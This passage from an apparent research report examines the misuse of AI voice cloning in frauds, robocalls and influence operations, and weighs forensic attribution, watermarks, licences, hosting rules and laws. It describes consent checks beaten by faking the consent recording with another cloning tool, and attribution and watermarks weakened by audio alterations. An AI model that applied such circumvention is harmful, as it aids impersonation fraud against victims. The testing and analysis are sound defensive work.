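The published breakdown is also incomplete. Every complaint is supposed to have exactly one crime type, but the types listed for AI-tagged complaints add up to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million, leaving 8,868 complaints (40%) and about $95 million unexplained. The missing complaints could raise any category's figure, so the shares in the table are approximate. The FBI also gives two totals for complaints that involve both AI and cryptocurrency, 7,623 in one table and 8,712 in another.

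### The Fideuram fraud

Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest lender. In February 2026, its chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp request for urgent help with an overseas transaction. The request appeared to come from Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026).

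Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram sembra uscita da un film* (2026), which draws on an investigation by *Corriere della Sera*, explains why the request seemed plausible. The fake Messina alluded to technical problems that prevented Intesa from acting directly. The total, nearly €100 million, was normal for this kind of transaction and well within the means of a bank that manages €450 billion.

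Molesini then got a call from someone who claimed to be Paolo Nastasi, managing partner of the Italian branch of the law firm A&O Shearman, and offered to act as an intermediary. Molesini knew Nastasi personally and thought he recognised the voice. He then received emails that seemed to come from the law firm, with details of the companies and accounts that were to receive the money. Molesini asked Fideuram's finance director to arrange the transfers, and €95 million ($108 million) left the bank, mainly for China and Hong Kong.

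Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities abroad. A bank in China returned about €40 million. In May, an Italian judge ordered another €13 million frozen in Portugal, according to il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026). These sums match the €53 million that Reuters reports as recovered. Il Giornale puts the total at €59 million, which is the €95 million minus the €36 million still missing. The thieves had moved the missing money through a chain of accounts and converted it into cryptocurrency.

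Prosecutors in Milan are investigating a 48-year-old Israeli man, but not Molesini. The evidence that the caller used a cloned voice comes from unnamed sources and the newspaper's reconstruction. No recording or forensic analysis of the call is public, and no account names the software.

If the reconstruction is right, the cloned voice probably mattered a great deal. Anyone can send a message under another person's name, so a cautious recipient would want to hear from somebody they trust, and the call seemed to provide that confirmation. But the fraudsters also needed a believable story, convincing emails and foreign accounts that could receive tens of millions of euros.

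The case also shows that a large fraud can stay out of the news for months. Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons, and the public learned of the theft only in late September. A researcher who searched the incident databases that summer would presumably have found no record of it.

Milan prosecutors have two similar cases, which they have not linked to Fideuram or to each other. Il Giornale reports that both involved cloned voices. In one, a manager at another bank authorised about €24 million in transfers in May 2026, and investigators recovered part of the money in Barcelona after it had passed through Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain. In the other, a smaller bank lost about €2 million and got some of it back from Croatia.

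Together, the three banks sent about €121 million. This is a sum of individual cases under investigation, not a national count, but it shows how much a few frauds can affect the total. The Fideuram transfers alone were more than three times the AI-tagged losses to business email compromise that the FBI recorded for all of 2025. Even the part still missing, about $41 million, exceeds those losses.

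Earlier cases were smaller. Il Post compares Fideuram with a 2024 fraud in Hong Kong that cost a company $25 million. An employee there was suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction, but was convinced by a video conference with a fake finance chief. Reuters reports that in 2025 fraudsters imitated an Italian minister's voice and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to transfer nearly €1 million, which he later recovered.

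### Harms that have no dollar value

Ranking harms by financial loss greatly understates some of the worst ones. The FBI tagged 214 complaints about the sexual abuse or exploitation of children as AI-related, with combined losses of $9,866, about a quarter of the average loss in a single AI-tagged complaint. It also tagged 763 complaints of harassment or stalking and 95 threats of violence. These figures don't separate voices from images or text, and fake images may well account for many of the cases.

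Evidence specific to voices is scarce. Hutiri and colleagues labelled only two of their 35 cases as online abuse, one of which also exposed private information. Their taxonomy has no separate entry for sexual abuse, and they mention non-consensual pornography only as a harm from image generators. Sexual recordings made with cloned voices may still go unreported, because victims may not know about them, and those who do have good reasons not to tell a journalist.

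Political fakes are easier to find, because the people who make them want an audience. Hutiri and colleagues describe three cases in which anonymous people circulated fake recordings of politicians, and judged that two were meant to polarise the public and one to influence an election. Some contained defamatory or hateful remarks, which could damage the politician's reputation even if the recording changed nobody's vote. The researchers also list the loss of trust in public information as a harm, but point out that harms to society often become visible only after many incidents. Counting fakes doesn't measure that loss, and the damage each one does could also depend on its timing and whether people believe it.

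Performers can lose income as well as control over their voices. Hutiri and colleagues identified eight cases of lost income. In five of them, companies had used voice actors' recordings to build synthetic voices. Many of the actors had signed contracts allowing unlimited use, but some signed in 2005 and 2016, before they could have foreseen what the companies would do with the recordings. The researchers count this as harm from creating a model rather than from misusing one. Withholding the model from the public would not help these actors if the company went on selling their voices.

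Sellers on Chinese shopping and second-hand sites also offer cloning software and unauthorised copies of people's voices, according to a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua in 齐鲁晚报's *个人声线被训练成AI语音包明码倒卖* (2026). Prices ranged from just over ten yuan to several hundred, and some sellers had completed more than a thousand transactions. People whose voices turn up in videos or advertisements mostly find out by chance. They then have to work out whether to sue the supplier of the recordings, the developer of the model or the platform.

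The same commentary describes family scams much like those in the United States. Callers imitate a child or grandchild, invent a car crash or an urgent medical bill, and persuade older people to transfer their savings. The commentary gives no total for the losses.

### Is there a before and an after?

Researchers would need figures from before and after an open release to see whether it increased misuse. The FBI did not record the AI tag in 2023 or 2024, so its count begins after the release of RVC, the open versions of SV2TTS and VALL-E X, and most of the other tools in this history. The City of London Police has also only just published its first Report Fraud Annual Assessment, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

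Older crime categories cover more years but are too broad to isolate voice cloning. Confidence and romance fraud, which includes distress scams, cost people aged 60 and over $357 million in 2023, $389 million in 2024 and $584 million in 2025. The increase from 2024 to 2025 was almost 40 times the FBI's figure for distress scams among people of all ages, so losses to cloned family voices could have doubled or fallen to zero without visibly changing the trend.

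Hutiri and colleagues noted a sharp rise in voice-related incidents in the OECD's database from March 2023, when RVC and 34j's easy version of so-vits-svc appeared. Open tools may have contributed to the rise, but journalists were also writing far more about generative AI that spring, and commercial cloning services were already available. The database can't show how much of the rise came from more misuse rather than more reporting, or which tools were responsible.

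The FBI's next report may allow a better test, because Alibaba released Qwen3-TTS in January 2026, almost exactly between the first year of the FBI's AI figures and the second. If the FBI keeps the tag, it will be possible for the first time to compare figures from before and after a major open release. The first year's total can't be used this way for VibeVoice, because Microsoft released and withdrew it in the middle of that year. A rise in the second year would still have several possible explanations, including better commercial tools and more victims who have heard of voice cloning. Monthly counts of complaints that specifically mention an imitated voice would narrow these down, and the FBI probably has enough data to produce them, since it receives almost 3,000 complaints a day.

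## Were the tools in known cases open or commercial?

The FBI's figures don't include which software was used to clone a voice. When journalists, investigators or the culprits have identified it, it has usually been a commercial service, most often ElevenLabs. But the tool is unknown in most cases, and the identified ones are a skewed sample, because a company's service is much easier to trace than a model running on somebody's laptop. Withholding open models would prevent very little misuse if the other cases followed the same pattern, but we can't tell from this sample whether they do.

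### The 4chan clips

ElevenLabs opened a test version of its voice cloning service to the public in January 2023. Later that month, users of the anonymous message board 4chan posted clips in which a voice like the actor Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf* and one like the commentator Ben Shapiro's made racist remarks about a congresswoman. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (2023) also reports a fake Bill Gates claiming that the COVID-19 vaccine causes AIDS.

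The evidence that these clips came from ElevenLabs is good but circumstantial. Vice found a 4chan post that contained many of the clips and a link to the ElevenLabs test version. The day after the clips appeared, the company wrote that it was seeing "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases", but it didn't identify any.

According to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes*, ElevenLabs users needed to upload only a one-minute recording of someone speaking to have the cloned voice read up to 2,500 characters of text. After the clips spread, ElevenLabs said it could trace any audio it had generated to a specific user. It was considering whether to require payment details or full identification, or to check every cloning request by hand.

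Tortoise, James Betker's free model, had been available for nine months by then, but running it took more technical skill than using a website. The 4chan users probably cared more about convenience and quality than about leaving no records.

### The Biden robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received an automated call in which a voice like Joe Biden's told them to save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services, investigated the calls with state officials.

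According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the political consultant Steve Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance on a Saturday morning. The acquaintance used ElevenLabs to make two versions of the fake message and sent them back 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid $150 for them. By Sunday evening, a calling company had placed 9,581 calls, which displayed a telephone number linked to an uninvolved Democratic organiser. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID, not for the cloned voice.

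Three pieces of evidence point to ElevenLabs:

- On 25 January, Pindrop, a company that sells deepfake detection, published an analysis that attributed the audio to ElevenLabs.
- Two days later, Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024) reported that the company had suspended the account of the person who made it. The source was an unnamed person familiar with the matter.
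- In February, the acquaintance, a New Orleans magician named Paul Carpenter, showed NBC News how he had made the recordings. He claimed that it took about 20 minutes, according to Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls*.

The FCC cites Pindrop and NBC News, rather than any records from ElevenLabs, to identify the software used. Even so, the evidence about the tool is stronger here than in any other case of a misused cloned voice. Carpenter's account also provided a rare test of forensic attribution, because Pindrop had named ElevenLabs a month before he spoke. Pindrop was right, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often the method fails.

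### Influence operations

Researchers have named a voice tool in at least one Russian influence operation. Recorded Future's *“Operation Undercut” Shows Multifaceted Nature of SDA’s Influence Operations* (2024) describes a campaign against Western support for Ukraine, which the security firm attributes to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company. Recorded Future's analysts found 1,190 videos in a sample of 400 social media accounts. Many had synthetic narration, which the analysts thought very likely came from several commercial tools, including ElevenLabs.

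The researchers ran clips through ElevenLabs' public classifier and found a match, according to the Odessa Journal. They did not name any of the other tools. Nothing suggests that the narrators' voices copied real people, so the campaign misused a speech generator but perhaps not voice cloning. The synthetic narrators lacked the Russian accents that could be heard in the campaign's human narrators. The videos attracted very little attention.

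A second campaign, Operation Overload, did use cloned voices. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Stolen voices*, the campaign imitated experts in videos made to look like news reports. Researchers could name only one of its tools, an image generator, according to WIRED's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. One researcher thought the campaign had used voice and image generators that are accessible to everyone, which could mean a website or a downloaded model. A database of AI incidents lists the case under *Unknown voice cloning technology developers*.

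### A parody traced to Tortoise

The clearest case involving an open tool is a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement from July 2024. Elon Musk reposted it on X, and his post had more than 133 million views within five days. Gupta (2024), in *VP Harris Deepfake Raises Election Integrity Questions*, reports that Pindrop divided the audio into four-second segments and judged 15 synthetic and six genuine. The genuine segments came from Harris's speeches. Pindrop traced the synthetic voice to Tortoise, the open tool.

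The parody's maker admitted using AI to imitate Harris but is not known to have named the tool. Gupta acknowledged that it might have been a commercial service built on Tortoise. Pindrop had found three websites that offered an imitation of Harris's voice, and one of them, 101soundboard, seemed to use Tortoise. Another was Jammable, which had withdrawn some of its famous singers' voices that spring. If the maker used 101soundboard, the tool was both open and commercial, so the case doesn't fit a count that separates the two.

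The original post was labelled a parody, so the case doesn't disprove Betker's view that Tortoise's imitations of public figures wouldn't fool most people.

Microsoft has acknowledged misuse of VibeVoice, another open tool, but has not described any cases. In music, the popularity of AI Hub suggests that many unauthorised imitations are made with open converters, but the makers of individual songs rarely say which converter they used.

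### Cases where the tool is unknown

Reports of known fraud cases seldom include the name of the software. In letters to voice cloning companies, Senator Maggie Hassan of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) listed several frauds, including the theft of more than $240,000 from a British energy company in 2019. In a more recent case, a man from New York took about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families, who said they had heard imitations of their relatives. The letters don't name the tool used in either case.

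Viral fakes can be just as hard to trace. A fake recording of Vice President JD Vance criticising Elon Musk got more than two million plays on TikTok, according to 404 Media's *Viral Audio of JD Vance Badmouthing Elon Musk Is Fake*. A detection company judged it likely fake, but the reporters could not identify the software that produced it.

| Case | Commercial tool | Open tool | Tool unknown | Who identified the tool, and how surely |
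|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan clips, January 2023 | ElevenLabs | | | Vice, from a link posted with the clips; probable |
| Biden robocall, January 2024 | ElevenLabs | | | The maker and Pindrop, both cited by the FCC; almost certain |
| Operation Undercut, from December 2023 | ElevenLabs and probably others | | | Recorded Future; "very likely", but not clearly cloning |
| Fake livestream of Elon Musk on YouTube, by August 2024 | ElevenLabs | | | Pindrop, according to *Pindrop tracks down the source of Kamala Harris deepfake*; no known confirmation |
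| Harris parody, July 2024 | Possibly a service built on Tortoise | Tortoise | | Pindrop, according to Gupta; no known confirmation |
| Misuse of VibeVoice, 2025 | | VibeVoice | | Microsoft; certain about the tool, silent about the cases |
| Imitation of Drake and The Weeknd, April 2023 | | | Unknown | |
| New Hampshire family scams | | | Unknown | |
| Operation Overload, early 2025 | | | Unknown | |
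| Fake recording of JD Vance | | | Unknown | |
| Fideuram fraud, February 2026 | | | Unknown | |
| Florida sheriff's office voicemail, October 2026 | | | Unknown | |

These cases are not a representative sample. Most involve famous people or large sums of money. The table has no cases of bullying at school or harassment by a former partner, where the victim is unlikely to be well known enough for a detection company to analyse the recording without being asked.

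### How forensic attribution works

Speech generators leave traces in their audio, many of them too faint for people to hear. To identify the generator behind a suspect recording, analysts collect clips from generators they know. A neural network reduces each clip, and the suspect recording, to a list of numbers that captures the traces. The analysts then look for the generator whose lists are most similar to the recording's.

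Balasubramaniyan (2024), in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, describes how the company looked for the tool used to make the robocall. It removed silence and noise, reduced the audio to telephone quality and cut it into 155 quarter-second segments. It then compared traces in the audio with those of 122 text-to-speech systems. It found a 99% likelihood that the audio came from "ElevenLabs or a TTS system using similar components". This doesn't rule out another developer's system, because developers often build on one another's work and their systems may leave similar traces.

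Attribution can also depend on which copy of a recording the analyst has. ElevenLabs' public classifier gave an 84% likelihood that ElevenLabs had generated the robocall when Pindrop tested its copy. Fortune reported a result of only 2% for the recording. Someone who had seen only the 2% result would probably have ruled ElevenLabs out.

When analysts try to identify the tool behind a clip, the best match is sometimes barely ahead of the next one. In an analysis of deepfakes in a public service announcement, Pindrop named ElevenLabs as the most likely source, with the rival service PlayHT as a close alternative. Even telling real speech from fake, which is a simpler task, was unreliable in 2024. PolitiFact tried four free or academic detectors on the robocall, and an expert told it that "you cannot rely on audio deepfake detectors today".

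### Where attribution fails

Two studies from 2026 examined, under controlled conditions, whether synthetic speech can be traced to its source. In *Understanding the Strengths and Weaknesses of SSL Models*, Pîrlogeanu, Stan and Cucu (2026) used four open text-to-speech designs, all trained on the same woman's voice. They saved ten versions of each, nine from different stages of training and the official one. Their classifier compared each test clip with a reference collection and attributed it to the source of the most similar clips.

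When the reference collection included examples of every version, the classifier scored about 0.98 out of 1 at naming the design and about 0.5 at naming the exact version. Random guessing among the 40 versions would have scored 0.025.

The scores fell sharply when the researchers changed part of a system. Replacing the decoder with one from another system lowered the score for naming the design to between 0.55 and 0.63, depending on which of two neural networks supplied the numbers. The researchers also fine-tuned each model on 500 clips of a different woman's voice. When the reference collection contained only the original models, the score for the fine-tuned ones was between 0.36 and 0.66. Guessing among four designs would have scored about 0.25.

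When the researchers added examples from the fine-tuned models to the reference collection, the score rose to about 0.99, which showed that fine-tuning had not erased the traces. Investigators can get such examples from a commercial service by opening an account and cloning the same voice, but if a criminal fine-tuned the model at home, they would have to seize the computer.

This is a particular problem with tools like RVC, whose users train a new model for every voice. RVC builds on VITS, one of the four designs in the study. But Pîrlogeanu and colleagues tested only text-to-speech, and voice conversion might give different results. Zero-shot cloning, which they also did not test, should be easier to trace because it leaves the weights unchanged and investigators can download the same model.

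*Perceptible or Not?* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten generators, including Qwen3-TTS, GPT-SoVITS and F5-TTS. On familiar material, the best classifier identified the right generator for 99.7% of clips, so open models leave recognisable traces. On a dataset with new speakers and new texts, its accuracy fell to 85.7%, and a second classifier's fell from 94.6% to 64.2%.

Changing one generator's emotion setting from neutral to angry also lowered accuracy on the new dataset by about 18%, though the same change made almost no difference for another generator. Small alterations to the finished audio weakened attribution too, in some cases severely, although most of the 20 listeners could not hear them. A criminal could make such alterations on purpose, and some ordinary audio processing might have a similar effect.

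Li and colleagues also gave their classifiers an easier problem than investigators face. Every clip came from one of the ten generators, so the classifiers were never tested on an unfamiliar model. In a real case, the culprit might have used a newly released model, and a system that always picks the closest match could lead an analyst to accuse the wrong company. Pindrop tries to reduce this risk by adding more systems to its comparisons, and had more than 350 by the time of the Harris parody.

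### Why the known cases favour commercial tools

A company that hosts a voice cloning tool can keep customer records, and investigators can question it. Klein (2024), a researcher at Pindrop, wrote that its analysis of the robocall had allowed further investigations by journalists and fact-checkers. Anyone could have downloaded Tortoise, so investigators who trace a recording to it have no customer records to check and no company to question.

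ElevenLabs audio is easier to identify than audio from most of its commercial rivals because anybody can check a suspicious clip with the company's public classifier. Recorded Future suspected that Operation Undercut used several services but could name only ElevenLabs, the one that offered such a check. ElevenLabs therefore appears often in the table partly because its audio is easier to identify and partly because it is popular.

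Many cloned voices also leave no recording to analyse. For example, parents rarely record a call from a supposed child in trouble. The scammers in the Florida case left a voicemail that analysts could try to trace, but no result is public, and Cole mentions no tool.

Commercial tools could make up a large majority of identified cases even if criminals didn't use them more often. Suppose criminals used commercial and open tools equally, and investigators identified the tool in one in five commercial cases but only one in fifty open ones. The public record would then contain ten commercial cases for every open one. These rates are invented, since nobody knows the real ones, but a difference of that size is plausible because a model run at home is much harder to trace than a commercial service.

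Commercial services may still have been misused more often than open tools in 2023 and 2024, when most of the identified cases occurred. The services were easy to use, and the open version of VALL-E X did not appear until seven months after the 4chan clips. Open tools such as Qwen3-TTS have since become much easier to use, so the older cases are a poor guide to which tools people misuse now.

Researchers could get a less biased answer by starting with recordings instead of solved cases. Police forces could collect every suspected voice clone reported to them over several months and have analysts compare the recordings with the output of commercial and open generators. The analysts would have to report how many recordings they could not identify, because that group would probably include those made with modified open models.

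### How well did commercial services prevent misuse?

The robocall and the 4chan clips show that keeping a model's weights private is not enough to prevent misuse. Carpenter needed only an ElevenLabs account and 20 minutes to make the robocall. Two organisations have tested how much the checks at companies like ElevenLabs would slow down someone like him.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024) covers six of the most popular cloning services, chosen by web traffic in May 2024. Researchers at the campaign group used public videos of eight politicians, including Biden, Donald Trump and Emmanuel Macron, and tried to make each voice read five false statements, such as a warning not to vote because of bomb threats. They ran 40 tests per service, 240 in all.

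The researchers got a convincing fake in 193 of 240 tests, or 80%. Safeguards stopped only 25, and the other 22 failed because the audio wasn't good enough. All 25 blocks came from ElevenLabs, which refused to clone five American and British politicians but allowed Macron and other European ones.

The study included 240 tests, but once a service had cloned a voice, the five statements usually gave the same result, so the evidence is closer to that of 48 tests. The researchers themselves also judged which fakes were convincing. Neither weakness undermines the finding against Speechify or PlayHT, which produced a convincing fake in every test.

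Three services, Descript, Invideo AI and Veed, required a recording of the speaker reading a specific statement. The researchers got past this check by generating the recording with another cloning tool. In theory, the same method would work on OpenAI's consent check for Custom Voices.

The reliability of a consent recording therefore depends on the least restricted cloning tool the applicant can get. Even if every commercial service adopted strict consent checks, an applicant could still fake the recording with an open model. Open release can thus make commercial services easier to misuse, even when investigators correctly name a commercial tool.

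Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, reviewed six voice cloning companies in March 2025. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Consumer Reports concluded in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four of the companies had failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Those four asked users only to declare, by ticking a box or similar, that they had the right to clone the voice.

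Resemble AI required a recording made in real time, but the testers got around this by playing existing audio from a computer, NBC Miami reported. Descript's spoken consent statement was the most effective check, though someone could still fake it with another cloning service.

| Service | Convincing fakes of politicians in 40 tests, May 2024 | Consent check for an ordinary person, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
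| ElevenLabs | 14 (25 blocked) | Declaration only |
| Speechify | 40 | Declaration only |
| PlayHT | 40 | Declaration only |
| Descript | 34 | Spoken consent statement |
| Invideo AI | 38 | Not tested |
| Veed | 27 | Not tested |
| Lovo | Not tested | Declaration only |
| Resemble AI | Not tested | Recording in real time |

ElevenLabs did best in the test that used politicians' voices, because it had a list of people whom customers could not clone. In the test that used an unknown employee's voice, its check was no better than Speechify's. Such a list might have stopped the robocall, but it can't protect private individuals, such as somebody's grandson.

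Most of the companies also knew little about their customers. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked for only a name and an email address, Claburn reported in The Register. An account opened with false details might be almost as hard to trace as a model run on a home computer. According to Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it’s me*, ElevenLabs charged $5 to create a clone, so it would at least have had a payment to trace.

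### What have the companies changed since?

ElevenLabs improved its protection of some politicians after the 4chan clips, one of which faked Biden announcing that American troops would go to Ukraine. Customers could still clone Biden's voice in January 2024, but by May the service blocked it. Speechify and PlayHT seem to have changed less. Ten months after they failed every test with politicians' voices, both still relied on customers to say they had permission.

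What has happened since March 2025 is less clear. In April 2026, Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and Veed, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026). In the letter to ElevenLabs, Hassan mentions its ban on cloning certain public figures, which the company calls "no-go voices", and asks what share of attempts it stops. Hassan also asks how many users the company has banned for scams, how it keeps them from returning, and whether it ever requires a recording made in real time.

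There are no known replies. ElevenLabs could presumably answer the questions about bans from its own records, and its answers would give researchers their first count of misuse at a major service.

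## What can limit misuse after a model is public?

A commercial service such as ElevenLabs can ban a customer who clones voices for fraud. Once a model's weights are public, its maker has to rely on measures that work without any control over the user's computer. The four main ones are watermarks in the audio, licences that forbid impersonation, the rules of the sites that host the files, and the law.

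How well each measure works depends on who is misusing the model. Casual users mostly run the software without changing it. A paid service built on an open model has a name, a bank account and customers it could lose. A determined criminal can change the code and hide.

### Watermarks

An audio watermark is a signal, too faint for people to hear, that one program adds to a recording so that another can find it later. The system that Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2025), in *FakeMark*, describe uses two neural networks, a generator and a detector:

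1. The generator reduces the speech to a compact set of numbers.
2. It adds a pattern that represents a message, in this case the name of the system that made the speech. The pattern goes only into the parts where somebody is talking.
3. It converts the result into a very quiet sound wave and adds this to the original speech.
4. The detector takes in the finished recording and estimates which message it contains.

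The researchers train the two networks together. They distort the marked recordings before the detector receives them, so that the networks learn to handle the distortion, and they penalise the generator for changes that people might hear.

Several open cloning models come with a watermark. Microsoft's VibeVoice had one in addition to its spoken disclaimer. Chatterbox, a free 2025 model from Resemble AI, marks every file it produces, and so does CSM, from the start-up Sesame. In a comment in CSM's code, Sesame asks programmers to leave the watermark in place, but it cannot enforce this because anyone who controls the code can choose not to add the mark. Kyutai left watermarks out of its text-to-speech model partly for this reason.

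Marks can also disappear by accident. Ge and colleagues tested whether detectors could identify the text-to-speech system that produced a clip. All the watermarks they tested gave perfect results on untouched audio. The researchers then applied 11 kinds of distortion, from background noise to deliberate attacks. AudioSeal, an established watermark, scored about 0.1 out of 1 under several of them, roughly what guessing would achieve. Timbre, another existing method, did much better overall but fell to 0.19 in its worst test.

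The researchers' own method, FakeMark, links each watermark to the traces a particular speech generator already leaves, so the detector has two sources of evidence. It scored at least 0.95 against the deliberate attacks, but only about a third under the most damaging distortion. The test covered only generators used to train the detectors, so it doesn't show how well FakeMark would work with a new one.

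Even a perfect watermark would identify only the audio that contains it. A recording without one could be genuine or come from a model that never adds one. Someone who gets a call from a supposed grandson also has no detector on the phone. Watermarks are most useful when a casual user posts a fake made with the standard software and the platform checks uploads for that software's watermark. A paid service can easily keep the watermark on, but a criminal has a strong incentive to use a version without it.

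### Licences that forbid impersonation

Many voice models, including VibeVoice and Qwen3-TTS, have licences that don't restrict impersonation. The terms for so-vits-svc are stricter, and Kyutai forbids cloning without consent in the conditions for its gated download.

Normally only the party that granted a licence can enforce it. A woman whose former partner clones her voice has no agreement with him about the software, so she would usually have to rely on other legal grounds. To enforce the licence, the model's maker would have to find him and prove that he used its model, which is hard when he ran it at home.

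The maker might also have to show that the licence binds the user. It is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights, because a training program sets them rather than a person. Without copyright, the maker would need to show that the user had accepted the licence as a contract, and someone who got the files from a friend may never have seen it.

Makers also have little to gain from suing. They would pay the legal costs, mostly for a stranger's benefit, and draw attention to the misuse of their own product. Some close before they could sue. Coqui, the company behind XTTS v2, announced in January 2024 that it was shutting down, but people can still download its model.

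No maker of an open voice model is known to have sued someone for breaking a ban on impersonation. Microsoft could have afforded a lawsuit over VibeVoice, but it had put its ban in the model's description, not in the licence.

A licence probably influences paid services most. A company that wants investors or large customers has to show that it has the right to use its software, and their lawyers will read the terms. Casual users often won't read them, and a ban on impersonation adds little risk for someone already committing fraud.

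### The rules of hosting sites

GitHub forbids projects that are designed for, or promote, using synthetic media to make non-consensual intimate images or disinformation. Hugging Face's content policy stresses consent and prohibits harassment. These rules depend largely on a project's purpose, so a general cloning tool with an ordinary description can comply even if some people misuse it.

New voice cloning tools keep appearing. In *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report*, Arata and Kurihara (2026) describe a model that clones voices from a short clip, and they direct readers to GitHub for the code and weights. They trained it on about 170,000 hours of speech from two existing collections.

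Neither site is known to have removed a general voice cloning model under its own rules. The owners deleted so-vits-svc and the larger VibeVoice model themselves.

Hosts can more easily act against a model of one named person, because its purpose is obvious. Civitai, a site mainly for image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Users moved many of them elsewhere, and in July 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting about 5,000. These were image models, but voice models would be just as easy to move.

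In October 2025, Hugging Face researchers Margaret Mitchell and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee also demonstrated a "voice consent gate", a technical check that requires speakers to read a newly written sentence of consent aloud before the model will clone their voice. Commercial services use similar checks. Such a gate could work on a website that runs the model for visitors, but people who download the weights can run them without it.

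Hosting rules mainly affect casual users, who search for models and may give up if they don't find one. A paid service only needs to download a model once to run it on its own servers. A criminal can do the same or get a copy from someone else.

### Laws against harmful uses

Laws on cloned voices differ in whether they apply to the person who makes a fake or to the person who supplies the tool.

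| Law | Position in late 2026 | Main target | Does it cover general cloning tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US robocall ruling | Issued February 2024 | Callers | No |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | People who share unauthorised imitations, and some suppliers of tools | Probably not |
| NO FAKES Act (US) | Blocked in the Senate in September | The same groups, nationally | No |
| EU AI Act, marking duty | In force for new and older systems | Suppliers of systems that generate audio | Yes, but only requires marking |

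The Federal Communications Commission ruled on 8 February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on telephone calls, so callers generally need prior consent to use them in automated calls. Because the consent must come from the person called, the rule protects people from unwanted calls but not from having their voices copied.

People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. For the 9,581 fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the lower amount would come to almost $4.8 million. But in June 2025 the Supreme Court decided that trial judges in such lawsuits don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the law.

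The Biden case also shows that punishment can be uncertain even when investigators know who was responsible. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him in June 2025 of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Lingo Telecom, a telephone company that carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. The FCC is not known to have taken any action against ElevenLabs.

Private lawsuits have worked better against people and companies with a public presence. In August 2025, a Berlin court ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 for using an imitation of Manfred Lehmann, the German voice of Bruce Willis, in two videos. The YouTuber was liable for using the voice, despite not having built a cloning tool.

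A month earlier, a federal court in New York had ruled in a case against Lovo, a commercial voice service. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage accused the company of obtaining their recordings under false pretences and selling clones of their voices under other names. The judge dismissed their trademark claims. He also rejected the argument that the clones infringed copyright in the recordings, because that copyright doesn't cover imitations.

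However, the judge let the actors continue with their claims under New York laws on consumer protection and on the commercial use of a person's voice. He did not decide whether Lovo had broken those laws, but the ruling suggests that a paid service can't avoid liability just because copyright doesn't protect a voice. The same reasoning could apply to a service that sells clones made with an open model.

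Fraud was already illegal everywhere these tools are popular, and a criminal who ignores the penalties for stealing someone's savings is unlikely to worry much about another for imitating a voice. Laws on how the tools are used have more effect on marketers and YouTubers who publish under their own names.

### Laws that reach makers and distributors

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which took effect on 1 July 2024, protects a person's voice from unauthorised use. It also allows lawsuits against anyone who supplies software or other tools whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission. Record companies can sue on behalf of artists who have exclusive contracts with them.

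The phrase "primary purpose" probably excludes most of the tools in this history. Qwen3-TTS, for example, can clone the voice of the user or a consenting patient as easily as a stranger's. No known court decision has applied the clause to an open model.

India's Bombay High Court went further in 2025. In an interim order for the singer Asha Bhosle, it considered that offering a tool that converts any voice into a celebrity's without permission violates the celebrity's rights. That reasoning could cover a service with a menu of famous singers. Whether it would cover RVC is less clear, because RVC's users have to supply the singer's recordings themselves.

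In the United States, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone a national right to control realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance. People could sue anyone who knowingly made an unauthorised replica available to the public. They could also sue anyone who knowingly distributed a product or service that meets one of three conditions:

- Its main design purpose is to replicate one or more specifically identified people without permission.
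- It has only limited commercially significant uses apart from this.
- The distributor promotes it for this purpose, or knowingly works with someone who does.

A separate clause protects the suppliers of all other tools from liability for the replicas their users publish. The bill would therefore apply to some finished voice models, but not to the general software people use to make them. Someone who shared an unauthorised model of Drake's voice could be liable, as could a website that advertised imitations of particular singers. The developers of RVC, VibeVoice and Qwen3-TTS would probably not be liable.

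The distinction will matter more as developers add cloning to broader systems. *AudioCALM* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents one model that generates speech, music and sound effects. It can clone a voice from a single embedding, but cloning is clearly not its main purpose.

Hosting sites would have to remove an unauthorised voice model after receiving a valid notice, or risk losing their legal protection. That would give singers, as well as people without a record contract, a way to get models of their voices taken down. Removal would not affect copies users had already downloaded.

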